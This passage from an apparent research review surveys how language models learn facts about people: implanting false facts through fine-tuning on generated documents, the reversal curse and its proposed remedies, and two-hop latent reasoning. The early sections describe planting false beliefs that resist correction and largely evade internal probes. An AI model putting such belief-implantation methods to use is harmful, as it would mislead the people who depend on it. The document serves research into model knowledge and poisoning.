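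Invented biographies don't contradict anything a model has already learned. Other researchers test whether models absorb false statements the same way as true ones by further training a finished model on documents that present a falsehood as fact.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 24 false claims, usually one at a time. For each claim, another language model wrote 40,000 documents, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. One claim, about a real person, was that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022. Others included a baking temperature for cakes that was 100°F too high and a law of gravity with the wrong exponent.

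Llama learned most of the plausible claims thoroughly. It used them in related tasks. For example, a model trained on the wrong baking temperature would write it into the code for a smart oven. It usually kept to the claims even when the researchers told it that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, and it argued for them through four rounds of debate with another model. In a separate test with a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made little difference. Llama held less consistently to claims that contradict basic science. The model trained on the wrong law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the error in a text.

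The best predictor of whether training implanted a false claim was the probability the original model gave to the false answer. This is a problem for relational facts, because a wrong mother or employer is seldom implausible. If several sites confuse Ann's mother with her aunt, nothing else a model has learned is likely to contradict the mistake. However, models generally adopted the false claims only after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and few private people are the subject of nearly that many. It's unclear how far this threshold applies to them, because it comes from additional training of a finished model, and for an obscure person there may be no earlier belief to overcome.

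Slocum and colleagues also planted 20 true and 20 false claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes on the model's internal activity to separate true statements from false ones. The probes identified most of the planted falsehoods, but missed all of those about events after the model's original training text ended and three of the five plausible ones about earlier events. Researchers may therefore be unable to tell a plausible error from a fact even with access to a model's internal activity.

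#### Variety and credibility

Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed how varied they were. This had little effect on the model's answers to direct questions but a large effect on whether it applied the claim elsewhere. These results differ from those for the invented biographies but are compatible with them, since even the least varied set consisted of paraphrases, not one repeated text.

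The apparent credibility of the documents had almost no effect. The model learned a claim about as well from documents that cited real, respected institutions as from documents that cited fictional ones or none. It helped more when the documents stated the claim directly and agreed with one another, as websites do when they copy a mistake from each other.

#### How far a false fact spreads

If a model has taken in a false fact, the probability it gives to claims that depend on that fact should change too. A forum post, *what happens when you train models on false facts*, tested this with three false claims in Llama models of 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. The author used probes to estimate the probability each model gave to the planted claim and to 20 related statements. In the larger model, the probability of the claim that the results of calculations depend on location rose by 0.54,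 and the probabilities of related statements rose by 0.16 on average. For false instructions on baking cakes, the probability of the claim rose by 0.38, but those of the related statements did not change. In the smaller model, the probabilities of related statements rose in all three cases, but so did those of some unrelated statements.

These patchy results don't necessarily mean that the model stored isolated sentences, because some of the related statements followed only loosely from the planted claim. One was that schools changed their science curricula after the discovery of a new dwarf planet. A better test would use statements that must be true if the planted claim is true. For example, a model trained on "Ann's mother is Fay" could be asked to list Fay's children, to see whether it includes Ann.

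*what happens when you train models on false facts* also reports that the training weakened the models' distinction between true and false statements in general. The gap in probability between obvious truths and obvious falsehoods shrank by an average of 0.15 in the 8-billion-parameter model. But training on mathematics problems shrank it by 0.13, so the false facts in the training text may not be the cause.

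Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found a narrower kind of damage. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, they compared their method of putting false facts in the prompt with 25 models, each trained on a single false claim. Judging by its internal activity, each model still represented false claims as false, except the one it was trained on. But the training made the models worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as Hogwarts or a made-up river, in a test of 24 real and 24 fictional names. If the effect extends to people, a model trained on one falsehood might be more likely to supply details about somebody who doesn't exist.

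### What the invented worlds leave out

Most of the models in these experiments are small. Zucchet and colleagues' models have 44 million parameters by default, and the largest in the 2023 experiments has 682 million. Wei and colleagues trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on up to 500 billion tokens, but Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion. The sudden jumps in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* suggest that large models may differ from small ones in more than their scores.

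The training text is also much tidier than text from the web. Each sentence states one fact outright, and no two people share a full name. A model reading real documents has to work out who "her mother" or "Mrs Smith" is, and keep several Ann Smiths apart. None of the experiments with invented biographies tests this, although confusing two people with the same name is an obvious way to get a relational fact wrong.

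The invented biographies also do not contradict one another, whereas real sources disagree about people, and some facts change, as when someone remarries. Planted falsehoods do conflict with what a model learned before, but the new documents agree with one another. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models resolved such conflicts in favour of the more frequent claim or the source that looked more trustworthy. Their own results give little support to the effect of apparent trustworthiness.

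The standard biographies link people to dates, places and organisations, but never to each other. An employer is one of 263 names that each appear thousands of times in the text, so a model has many chances to learn them. A person's mother may be named only in connection with that person, so a model has to learn her name as well as the link. The questions also run in only one direction, from the person's name to the detail. Allen-Zhu and Li cover the reverse direction in a separate part of their series.

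## Answering when the relation is turned round

Someone who learns that Ann's mother is Beth can usually also say whose mother Beth is, but language models that predict the next token often can't. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse* and tested for it with invented and real celebrities. A model that can use this fact in only one direction has stored something about Ann, but less than the triple (Ann, mother, Beth).

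### Invented people, one order

Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on short sentences about celebrities who don't exist. For 30 of them, the name came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For another 30, the description came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, all in the same order. The researchers also included a third group of facts in both orders, to give the model a chance to learn that such statements can be turned round. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did not learn this:

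| Order in the training text | Direct questions | Reverse questions |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

A score of zero could hide a small improvement, so the researchers also checked probabilities. Given a description, the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the training set. This held in all 12 training runs, across four sizes of GPT-3. Training on more documents did not help, and Llama-7B failed in the same way.

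These models learned the facts during fine-tuning, but models learn most of what they store about real people in pretraining. Allen-Zhu and Li removed that difference by training models from scratch on their invented biographies, which all begin with the person's name. They then gave the models all six details about a person and asked for the name. Accuracy was close to zero, even with five varied biographies per person, which had been enough for nearly perfect answers to direct questions. It did not improve with larger models, with 50 times as many people, or with reverse questions about half of the people added to the training text. It improved only when the biographies gave some of the details before the name. Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that language models cannot serve as databases.

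Repetition doesn't seem to solve the problem either. The web contains many copies of *Pride and Prejudice*, all with the sentences in the same order. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave GPT-4 a sentence from the novel, it produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the preceding one 0.8% of the time. Few people could produce the preceding sentence, so we can't infer much from this comparison alone about how models differ from us.

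### Real parents and their famous children

Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on IMDb. It answered 79% of these queries correctly, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When the researchers asked it to name a child of each parent, it named the celebrity for only 33% of the pairs. For example, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Cruise as her son.

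The two percentages are hard to compare because they have different bases. The 79% is a share of all the queries about parents, while the 33% is a share of only the pairs that GPT-4 had answered correctly in the forward direction, so its forward score on those pairs is 100%. If the researchers had started with parents whose children GPT-4 could name, its reverse score would have been 100%.

GPT-4 had ten attempts at each reverse question and needed to succeed only once. On a single attempt, it was right 28% of the time. However, the prompt asked for any child of the parent, and a correct answer naming the celebrity's brother or sister did not count. GPT-4 may also have declined some questions because OpenAI had trained it to protect people's privacy. Berglund and colleagues therefore repeated the test on Llama-1 models, which had not had such training, and these were also much better at naming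 the parent than the child.

The more serious difficulty is that parents are less written about than their famous children. An article about Cruise may mention his mother, but few texts begin with Mary Lee Pfeiffer and go on to her son. Berglund and colleagues suggest that this is why GPT-4 fails, but they call the result tentative because they could not inspect its training text. Their explanation fits the reversal curse, since a model that could turn facts round would not need text in both orders. But GPT-4 may instead have seen the name "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" too rarely to link it to anything. The experiments with invented people largely rule out this second explanation for their own results, because each name appeared as often as its description.

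### Why learning one direction need not teach the other

Suppose the training text says "Ann's mother is Beth". Training on this sentence raises *p*(Beth | Ann's mother is), the probability of "Beth" given the words before it. A reverse question depends on a different probability, *p*(Ann | Beth is the mother of). The sentence doesn't train the model to make this prediction, because the model predicts "Ann" before "Beth" appears.

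In probability theory, Bayes' rule connects the two directions:

*p*(Ann | Beth) = *p*(Beth | Ann) × *p*(Ann) / *p*(Beth)

A language model computes each probability from the words to the left, and the loss does not penalise it for giving inconsistent answers in the two directions. It does not keep a single table of how often names occur together, which would update both directions at once.

The same asymmetry appears in the weights. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof by Zhu and colleagues for a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the network behind most language models. In this network, one weight determines how strongly the input "Ann" favours the output "Beth", and a separate weight determines how strongly the input "Beth" favours the output "Ann". Training on the fact in the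 forward direction, from Ann to Beth, strengthens only the first weight. The probability of the forward answer approaches one, while the reverse answer remains no better than a guess.

Larger networks have more ways to store a fact, and a training update could in principle add information about Ann to the model's representation of Beth. Berglund and colleagues suggest that this doesn't happen because the update is "myopic", meaning that it depends on predicting Beth from Ann now, not on having to predict Ann from Beth later.

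If this explanation is right, models trained differently should do better. Masked diffusion models learn to restore words hidden at random positions, so they sometimes have to fill the gap in "___ is Beth" with "Ann". According to Jeon and colleagues, the reversal curse is much weaker in these models. To explain this, they show that a one-layer model of this type uses the same stored link from Beth to Ann whether Beth comes after the gap, as in this example, or before it, as in a reverse question. However, *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites recent findings that reversal failures persist in models that read in both directions, possibly because names are split into several tokens or because the data favour one direction.

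### Attempts to remove the effect

#### Reading the text backwards

The most direct remedy is to make the model predict the first name from the second. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on every text twice, once as written and once in reverse order. The best versions kept names or short runs of words intact, so a sentence about Cruise's birth would begin with "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and end with "born was Cruise". For facts stated with the name first, this method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on reverse questions about invented celebrities from 0% to between 90% and 99%.

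With the method, models trained on the invented biographies could name about 99% of people from all six details, but almost nobody from a birth date alone. The reversed biographies put the name after the other details, so the models linked the name to the details as a set rather than to each one separately.

Golovneva and colleagues also used reverse training to pretrain a model with 1.4 billion parameters on ordinary text. Given a celebrity's parent, the model named the celebrity 3.6% of the time, compared with 0.9% for a standard model trained with the same amount of computation. Given the celebrity, the reverse-trained model named the parent 0.8% of the time. These scores are too low to support a firm conclusion, but they suggest that naming a celebrity from an obscure parent is not inherently harder than naming the parent from the celebrity.

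More web text is unlikely to make such methods unnecessary. Golovneva and colleagues point out that many facts appear rarely or only once, and a fact that appears once appears in only one order.

#### Facts in the prompt

Models have little trouble reversing a fact when it is in the prompt. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on the invented celebrity facts. Its score on reverse questions was nearly perfect when the prompt contained the whole training set, but close to zero when they fine-tuned it on the same facts instead.

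The test compared the probability of the right name with those of three wrong ones, so random choices would have scored 25%. The fine-tuned model did worse than that because it favoured names it had learned to produce during training, whatever the question. Its near-zero score therefore partly reflects this bias and is a poor measure of what the model had stored about the right person.

Lampinen and colleagues then had a model draw inferences from the training sentences, including reversals, and added these inferences to the training text. Fine-tuning on the expanded text raised the score to about the level reached when the facts were in the prompt. The model could evidently work out the reversals, but ordinary fine-tuning had not led it to do so.

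They also found that fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals, an exception to the usual failure, on a set of facts about 110 categories of animals and objects in which every term was an invented word. The model may have inferred these answers from related facts. The same might happen with a well-documented family, though this experiment did not involve people.

#### Sentences that seem to add nothing

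Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, tried to avoid showing the model any fact in reverse. They paired real first names at random to make 100 couples, and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on facts such as "Alice's husband is Bob". Trained on these facts alone, the model could name almost none of the wives when given the husband. When the researchers added an "identity bridge", statements that link a person to themselves, accuracy rose to about 50% for both couples and parent-child pairs.

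The wording of the bridge mattered a great deal. "The name of Alice is Alice" did not help at all, although it should have worked according to the theory for a one-layer network. The version that worked combined "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" with "The name of Bob is Bob" and six copies of each forward fact. It never puts Bob's name before Alice's, but it gives the model practice at producing "Alice" as somebody's wife. Saying that the bridge contains no information about the reverse relation therefore slightly overstates the result.

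The method also works poorly on longer names. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the researchers replaced names with single-token numbers, but only 10% for three-token names such as "Catalina", and most full names are at least that long. The model also tended to repeat the name in the question, answering that the wife of Bob is Bob.

#### One fact or two?

A model that answers correctly in both directions may still have stored each direction as a separate fact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, looked for signs of this inside two models trained to fill in hidden words. BERT-large scored 86.4% on reverse questions about the invented celebrities. Gemma-3 4B, a next-token model, scored 45.0% after training on passages that were each preceded by a copy with some words hidden. Models scored 0% on reverse questions when training never required them to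 predict the name that came first.

Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the models' internal activity as they answered direct and reverse questions about the same fact. The two patterns were far apart, though they should have been similar if a model had a single record of the fact. The researchers also trained a probe to recognise the step from a fact to its reverse. In Gemma, the probe could not distinguish this step from a step between two unrelated facts. In BERT-large, it mostly confused the step with one between two facts about the same person.

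These results suggest that the models store "Ann's mother is Beth" and "Beth's child is Ann" separately. They don't prove it, because the probe could detect only linear patterns and the models might connect the two facts in a more complicated way. The training sets also stated many other facts in both orders, which may have led the models to learn each direction separately.

### Two ways to write the same facts

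Detkov and Thomson (September 2026) reported in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* that a small change of phrasing can lead a model to infer facts that its training text leaves out. They took about 512 people and their relations from Wikidata and gave the people new names, so that pretraining would not help. They then wrote two training sets describing chains of two relations. One names the person in the middle, as in "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", and the other omits her, as in "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". Both sets also included single relations, such as who Dana's parent is.

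Detkov and Thomson fine-tuned four models, ranging from 270 million to 4 billion parameters, on each phrasing. They tested the models on relations that were left out of the training text but followed from the rest of it. To answer correctly, a model had to give the right name a higher probability than every wrong name in the set.

| Held-out relation | Middle person named | Middle person omitted |
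|---|---|---|
| Predecessor, from successor (or the other way round) | About 1% | 45% |
| Grandparent, from two parent relations | About 1% | 73% |
| Child, from parent (or the other way round) | Failed | Failed |

The figures are averages over the four models, with one training run each, and the 1% is an average over the first two rows.

Omitting the middle person's name probably helps because the model then has to infer who she is. To complete "Dana's parent's parent is", the model has to get from "Dana's parent" to Vera without seeing the name Ines. It also learns elsewhere that Ines's parent is Vera. An efficient way to fit both sentences is to represent "Dana's parent" the same way as "Ines". If the sentence names Ines, the model can use her name instead.

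Detkov and Thomson use a simplified model to show how this leads to reversal. In the model, each person is a vector *x*, and each relation is a matrix *M* that turns one person's vector into another's. Suppose the text says that Bram is Dana's successor, but never that Dana is Bram's predecessor.

1. The phrasing that omits the middle person encourages *M*<sub>successor</sub> *x*<sub>Dana</sub> = *x*<sub>Bram</sub>.
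2. For many other people the text gives both directions. Going to their successor and back to the predecessor leads to the same person, so the model learns that *M*<sub>predecessor</sub> *M*<sub>successor</sub> leaves every vector unchanged.
3. It follows that *M*<sub>predecessor</sub> *x*<sub>Bram</sub> = *M*<sub>predecessor</sub> *M*<sub>successor</sub> *x*<sub>Dana</sub> = *x*<sub>Dana</sub>.

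The model can now name Dana as Bram's predecessor. The first step fails if the text always names the middle person, because the loss then requires only that the model output the word "Bram", and many internal vectors other than *x*<sub>Bram</sub> would produce that word. In small networks trained from scratch on abstract versions of such relations, hiding the middle item raised accuracy on held-out facts from under 1% to an average of 96%.

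The second step relies on chains that return to the person they started with, much like "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". But Ma and colleagues wrote such a sentence for every person they tested. Detkov and Thomson held out the relevant relation, so their models had to apply a pattern learned from other people. Their 45% is therefore better evidence of a general rule than the 50% from the identity bridge.

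The 73% for grandparents is less impressive than it looks. The training text never says "Dana's grandparent is Vera", but it can say "Dana's parent's parent is Vera", so the model has little to do except treat "parent's parent" as equivalent to "grandparent". When Detkov and Thomson removed such sentences in the abstract setting, accuracy fell from 92% to 50%. The same caution applies to their larger experiment, which used Wikipedia-style articles about 1,019 or 4,086 renamed people. Models with 4 to 14 billion parameters answered 81% of held-out grandparent questions correctly on average after training on the phrasing that omits the middle person, and almost none after training on the phrasing that names that person. Still, both kinds of article mentioned the person and the grandparent in the same sentence, so the phrasing made a difference.

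### Why parents and children are harder

In these data, each successor has one predecessor, but a parent can have several children. If Beth is the mother of both Ann and Dan, going from Ann to her mother and then to her mother's child may lead to Dan. The second step of the derivation above therefore fails for parents and children. The logical rule has no exceptions, since anyone whose mother is Beth is a child of Beth. But the models seem to learn that following a relation and then its inverse leads back to the same person, which is true only in families with one child.

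Detkov and Thomson tested this on invented family trees of 1,024 people. Every parent had one child, and the researchers varied the chance of a second. They trained small networks with the middle person hidden:

| Chance of a second child | Accuracy on held-out relations |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99% |
| 10% | 63% |
| 20% | 35% |
| 50% | 13% |
| 75% or more | 3% or less |

The researchers then went back to families with one child and added random false statements about who was whose child. When these disrupted return trips between child and parent as much as siblings had, accuracy fell by about the same amount, so siblings affected the networks much as errors in the data did. Parents in the Wikidata set had an average of 2.5 children, which would explain why both phrasings failed there. The test did not count siblings as wrong answers, so ambiguity in the question does not explain the failure.

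The identity bridge worked for parents and children because Ma and colleagues gave each parent one child. If Alice's father has other children, "The child of Alice's father is" has more than one correct ending. If Detkov and Thomson are right, these repairs should work best for marriage, which is close to one-to-one, and poorly for employers and co-authors. Neither paper tested those relations between real people.

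### Missing understanding or one-way access?

Berglund and colleagues described the reversal curse as "a basic failure of logical deduction" in training. They also found that GPT-3 could reverse the same statements almost perfectly when they were in the prompt. The model therefore had some ability to make the deduction, but couldn't apply it to a fact stored in its weights when given the second name.

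Models that cannot recall a fact in reverse can often still recognise it in a multiple-choice test. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six chat models on the invented celebrities. When the training text put the name first, the models correctly answered only 0.3% to 3.9% of open questions that gave the description and asked for the name. When the researchers offered four names, the models chose the right one 65% to 78% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Lin and colleagues took this as evidence that the models understand the link but are poor at recalling it in reverse.

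The success has a simpler explanation, which Lin and colleagues' other results support. When the question lists the names, a model can go from each name to its description, the direction it learned, and pick the name that matches. Models trained on text that put the description first could not do this. They correctly answered 85% to 94% of open questions asking for the name, but did no better than chance when choosing from four names. When the researchers asked for the relevant fact before the answer, the models usually began with a name, and sometimes attached the wrong description to it. One credited "Abyssal Melodies" to Xavier Pendleton, although its training text had named Uriah Hawthorne. Recognition in these tests therefore seems to depend on recall in the trained direction, and is weak evidence that the models stored a link in the other direction.

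On balance, the evidence suggests that models can recall these facts in only one direction, rather than that they lack understanding completely. Training in the forward direction did not even raise the probability of the right name in the reverse direction, so the limitation is more than a difficulty in putting an answer into words. People also find it harder to recite the alphabet backwards, but Berglund and colleagues know of no human case in which learning one direction gives no help at all with the other.

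A model can recall a fact in one direction but not the other, so a wrong answer to a reversed question is weak evidence that the model hasn't stored the forward fact. A correct answer is also hard to interpret, because the training text may have stated the fact in both orders.

A model can sometimes get round the problem by writing out intermediate steps. Allen-Zhu and Li found that GPT-4 could identify the Bible verse before a given one by recalling the verse's number, subtracting one and recalling the text for the new number. Asked to name a woman's child, a model could list possible children and check who each one's mother is. That might work for Tom Cruise, who would appear in any long list of film stars. It is much less likely to work for Ann, because a model would have no reason to list her.

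## Chaining two relations together

A model can copy an answer only if some document contains it. Suppose a model has stored ten facts about each person, and each fact names another person. There are then a hundred two-hop questions about each person, and nobody has written down the answers to most of them. Unless the model guesses or finds a shortcut, it has to look up the person in the middle and use that to look up the answer. Researchers call this composing the facts.

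*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" The answer depends on two facts, that Steven Spielberg directed *Jaws* and that he was born in 1946. The question doesn't mention Spielberg, so a model that answers immediately has to find his name internally and then his birth year.

### Shortcuts

A model can correctly answer "1946" when asked for the birth year of the director of *Jaws* without chaining the two relations. Many pages about Spielberg mention both the film and his year of birth, so the model may have linked the two directly. It may default to Spielberg whenever a question mentions a film director, whatever the film. It could also guess a year about 30 years before the film came out and happen to be right. Some questions even contain the name of the middle item, such as those about the founder of the Walt Disney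 Company.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, checked for two of these shortcuts by deleting parts of the question. One of their questions was "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the middle item is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. If a model also answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is", they discarded the question for that model. This removed 10% to 14% of their 82,020 questions, depending on the model.

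### The compositionality gap

Press and colleagues named the problem in 2022, in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, define the gap as the share of two-hop questions where a model fails to combine the two facts, out of those where it knows both. If a model knows both facts for 100 questions and answers 60 correctly, its gap is 40%. The measure excludes questions with a fact the model doesn't know, so ignorance doesn't count as a failure to combine facts. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, report that Press and colleagues found the gap persisted in models with up to 175 billion parameters.

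### Real facts, from memory and from the prompt

*ImplicitHop* measures the same failure in current open models. Detkov, Karish and colleagues built chains of one to six facts from Wikidata, using 30 relations that have a single answer, such as father, founder, director and birth year. To remove shortcuts, they dropped any chain where Wikidata directly linked two items that were not neighbours in the chain, or where an earlier item's name contained a later item. They kept 200 chains of each length and tested each model only on chains for which it could recall every fact separately. They switched off thinking, so the models had to answer at once.

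For comparison, the researchers put the facts in the prompt under invented names, which made the models' memory useless. They mixed in 16 other chains with the same relations, so that a model had to follow the right one from its start. The table shows results for DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models:

| Facts to combine | Facts in the prompt | Facts in memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 37–64% |
| 4 | 81% (Kimi) | At most 12% |
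| 6 | 4–29% | 2–6% |

The models could evidently follow a two-hop question and combine its facts, but they had trouble when they had to recall both facts from their weights. When the prompt gave the facts with real names, so that the models could use both the prompt and their weights, they answered 36% to 71% of six-fact questions correctly.

The scores from memory may still be too high, because the filter removes only links that Wikidata records. Wikidata has no direct link between *Jaws* and 1946, but many web pages mention both. The chains also connect popular items, and a model may be worse at combining facts about obscure people even if it can recall each one.

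Relations with a single answer are also easier to chain than those that can have several, such as a person's children, colleagues or co-authors. In a second test, Detkov and colleagues gave the three models a prompt listing all the connections among 50 to 60 random labels, each connected to about three others on average. The models could nearly always name a direct neighbour of a given label, but could name a label exactly two connections away only 9% to 40% of the time.

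Smaller models may struggle even when each relation has a single answer and is stated in the prompt. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, then gave them three people's birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another. No model reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing when it had to join two of these statements to find a birth year.

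### The strongest models tested

*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tested models on questions that web pages are unlikely to answer directly, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Always giving the most common answer to a type of question would score under 5%. On two-hop questions, GPT-4 scored 9.7%, Claude Opus 4 scored 17% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 46%. On three-hop questions, Opus 4 scored 5% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 18%.

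When Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question, Opus 4's score on two-hop questions rose to 31% and Gemini's to 60%. Gemini's score on three-hop questions rose to 34%. The numbers contain no information about the answer, but they give the network more positions at which to compute before it replies. All the models were at or near chance on four-hop questions.

Google doesn't let users switch off Gemini's thinking, so Greenblatt used a workaround and rejected any reply that contained thinking. He puts the chance that hidden thinking greatly inflated the scores at a little under 10%. The questions are also more about prizes, chemical elements and American states than families or colleagues. Still, the rise in scores from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro would be hard to explain if there were a fixed limit on what language models can combine. Later models may well do better, although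 Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4.

### Invented people

With invented people, researchers can be sure that no earlier text links the two ends of a chain. Karmim and colleagues added a friend and an enemy to each of 100,000 invented biographies like Allen-Zhu and Li's, and trained small models on them. The models recalled 97% of single facts but correctly answered about 1% of questions such as when someone's closest friend was born.

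The researchers then added sentences that combined two facts, but only about one group of people. Sentences that left out the middle person's name raised accuracy on two-hop questions about this group to 54%, and a mixture of formats raised it to 76%. Sentences that named the middle person had almost no effect by themselves. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* reports a similar effect of phrasing. Accuracy for everyone else stayed at 1% to 2% regardless of format. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations specific to the people in the combined sentences rather than a general way of composing facts.

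Their largest model had 774 million parameters, but much larger ones fail a similar test. Balesni, Korbak and Evans fine-tuned four already trained models, including GPT-4o, on text about 693 invented couples and the spouses' cities of birth. For 450 couples, the text also included two-hop questions with their answers. For the other 243, the models recalled each fact but did no better than chance when asked directly where someone's spouse was born. They did well when they could first write down who the spouse was.

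Two changes to the experiment produced some success. When both facts appeared in the same training document, Llama 3 8B answered some two-hop questions without writing anything first. Biographies often group facts this way, giving a husband's name and birthplace on one page. Balesni and colleagues suspect that the model then takes a shortcut, learning to predict the birthplace directly from the wife's name.

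The other change gives better evidence of composition. The researchers trained Llama on only the first fact, for example that the invented Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. The second fact, who created Scala, had to come from its earlier training. Llama correctly answered about 20% of two-hop questions, such as who created her favourite language. No document could have linked her to Scala's creator, so the model must have combined the facts. It got the second fact right only about 65% of the time, which limited its two-hop score.

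### Why the second lookup fails

A transformer processes its input through a stack of layers in a fixed order. To answer the question about *Jaws*, the model has to identify Spielberg in one layer and retrieve his birth year in a later one. If the birth year is stored only in earlier layers, the model identifies Spielberg too late to retrieve it.

Biran and colleagues looked for this in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They found that the middle item usually appeared in the early layers and the final answer in later ones. They then took questions that a model had got wrong even though it could recall both facts, copied its internal state from a later layer back into an earlier one, and let it continue. This corrected up to 66% of the errors, a generous figure because a question counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked. In four of the six models, the middle item appeared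 later on average for wrong answers than for correct ones, but in the other two it appeared slightly earlier.

In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) tested the timing more directly by inserting a model's internal representation of the correct middle item at different layers. Inserting it in the early to middle layers raised accuracy from 3–6% to 20–26%, compared with 22–34% when the question named the item. Inserting it in late layers did not help.

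Timing can't be the whole explanation. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half the chains would have their facts in a workable order, yet Balesni and colleagues' models performed no better than chance. When they forced Llama to learn the first facts in its lower layers and the second facts in higher ones, it still failed to chain them.

#### Upper layers that only produce answers

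Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer network on 40,000 random facts about 2,000 symbols, along with two-hop examples that drew on 95% of those facts. After long training, the network could answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had been used in the two-hop examples. It failed if the second fact had appeared only by itself, even though it could recall that fact and had found the middle item by layer five.

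One proposed explanation is that when a network answers a question about a single fact, its lower layers look up the answer and its upper layers only turn it into output. The upper layers therefore never learn to look up that fact. A two-hop question requires the upper layers to look up the second fact, because the lower layers are used to find the middle item.

If this is right, letting the network use the same layers twice should help. Zhang and colleagues made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, so that both lookups could draw on the same stored facts. Accuracy on the questions the network had failed rose to 97% when the first fact had appeared in two-hop examples, and to 84% when neither fact had. With sentences based on Wikidata, the figures were 79% and 66%.

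Reusing layers may not be enough under ordinary training. In Zhang and Chen (2026), *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, a network that reuses its layers answered almost no two-hop questions whose middle item had never been a middle item in training. The training text contained fewer two-hop sentences per fact than in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Zhang and Chen then built three network designs that turn the middle item back into the form of an input word before the second pass. Two of them answered at least 98% of the questions when trained to predict only the final answers.

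When trained to predict every token, as language models are, one of the two successful designs never learned to chain two relations, and the other reached an average accuracy of 78% before falling to 49%. The second design still recalled every individual fact and usually found the right middle item, the one that links the two relations. Giving it the correct middle item raised accuracy by no more than 18 percentage points, so most of the loss was in the second lookup. These networks had a few million weights and were trained on only two types of sentence, so the same decline may not occur in large models.

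#### Facts added later

Fine-tuning seems to add another obstacle. Shi fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on changed facts, such as a person's new country of citizenship. The models repeated the new facts 97% to 100% of the time, but correctly answered only about 30% of two-hop questions that depended on them, such as who was the new country's head of state. With their original facts, they correctly answered 51% to 54% of questions about the same chains. In most cases, the models' internal representation of the phrase "the country she is a citizen of" still resembled the old country more than the new one. Training this representation to resemble the new country raised accuracy to between 62% and 71%, without any two-hop examples. The models could therefore already do the second lookup, but fine-tuning had taught them to produce the new country's name without changing the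 representation that the lookup used.

### Writing out the steps

Once a model writes "Steven Spielberg directed *Jaws*", his name is part of its input. It can then look up his birth year as it would for any single-fact question, starting again from the first layer. With thinking on, Opus 4.5 answered 96.8% of Greenblatt's questions correctly, and at least 95% at each length. It recalled 99.7% of the single facts, so thinking closed nearly all of the gap between recalling facts and chaining them.

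This is good evidence that the facts are usable. The model has to identify and recall the right fact first, then use it to answer a question that may never have appeared in its training text. A model that has only learned how sentences about *Jaws* tend to continue could not do this reliably. But success with written steps doesn't show that the weights store any connection between the film and the year. A clerk can find Ann's grandmother in a register of births by looking up two entries, even if no entry names them both.

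Thinking also can't supply a fact that the model can't recall in the required direction. To name Ann's brother, a model might first write that her mother is Beth, and then need to recall Beth's other children. If its training text says only "Dan's mother is Beth", the model has to recall that fact in reverse, and will probably fail.

The tests also leave out chains containing facts the model doesn't know, but users can't filter their questions this way. If a model recalls each of two facts 80% of the time, independently, it will recall both for only 64% of questions. If it names the wrong woman as Ann's mother, everything it then says may be true of that woman but false of Beth, Ann's actual mother. If the model writes out its steps, the reader can at least see which woman the answer is about.

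## What finished models answer about people

Tests of two-hop questions start from single facts that a model can already recall. To find out how many such facts finished models can recall about real people, some researchers ask prepared questions and count the right answers. Others ask a model for everything it can recall about a subject and check its claims. The two approaches seem to give conflicting results for obscure people.

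### Ten questions about each fact

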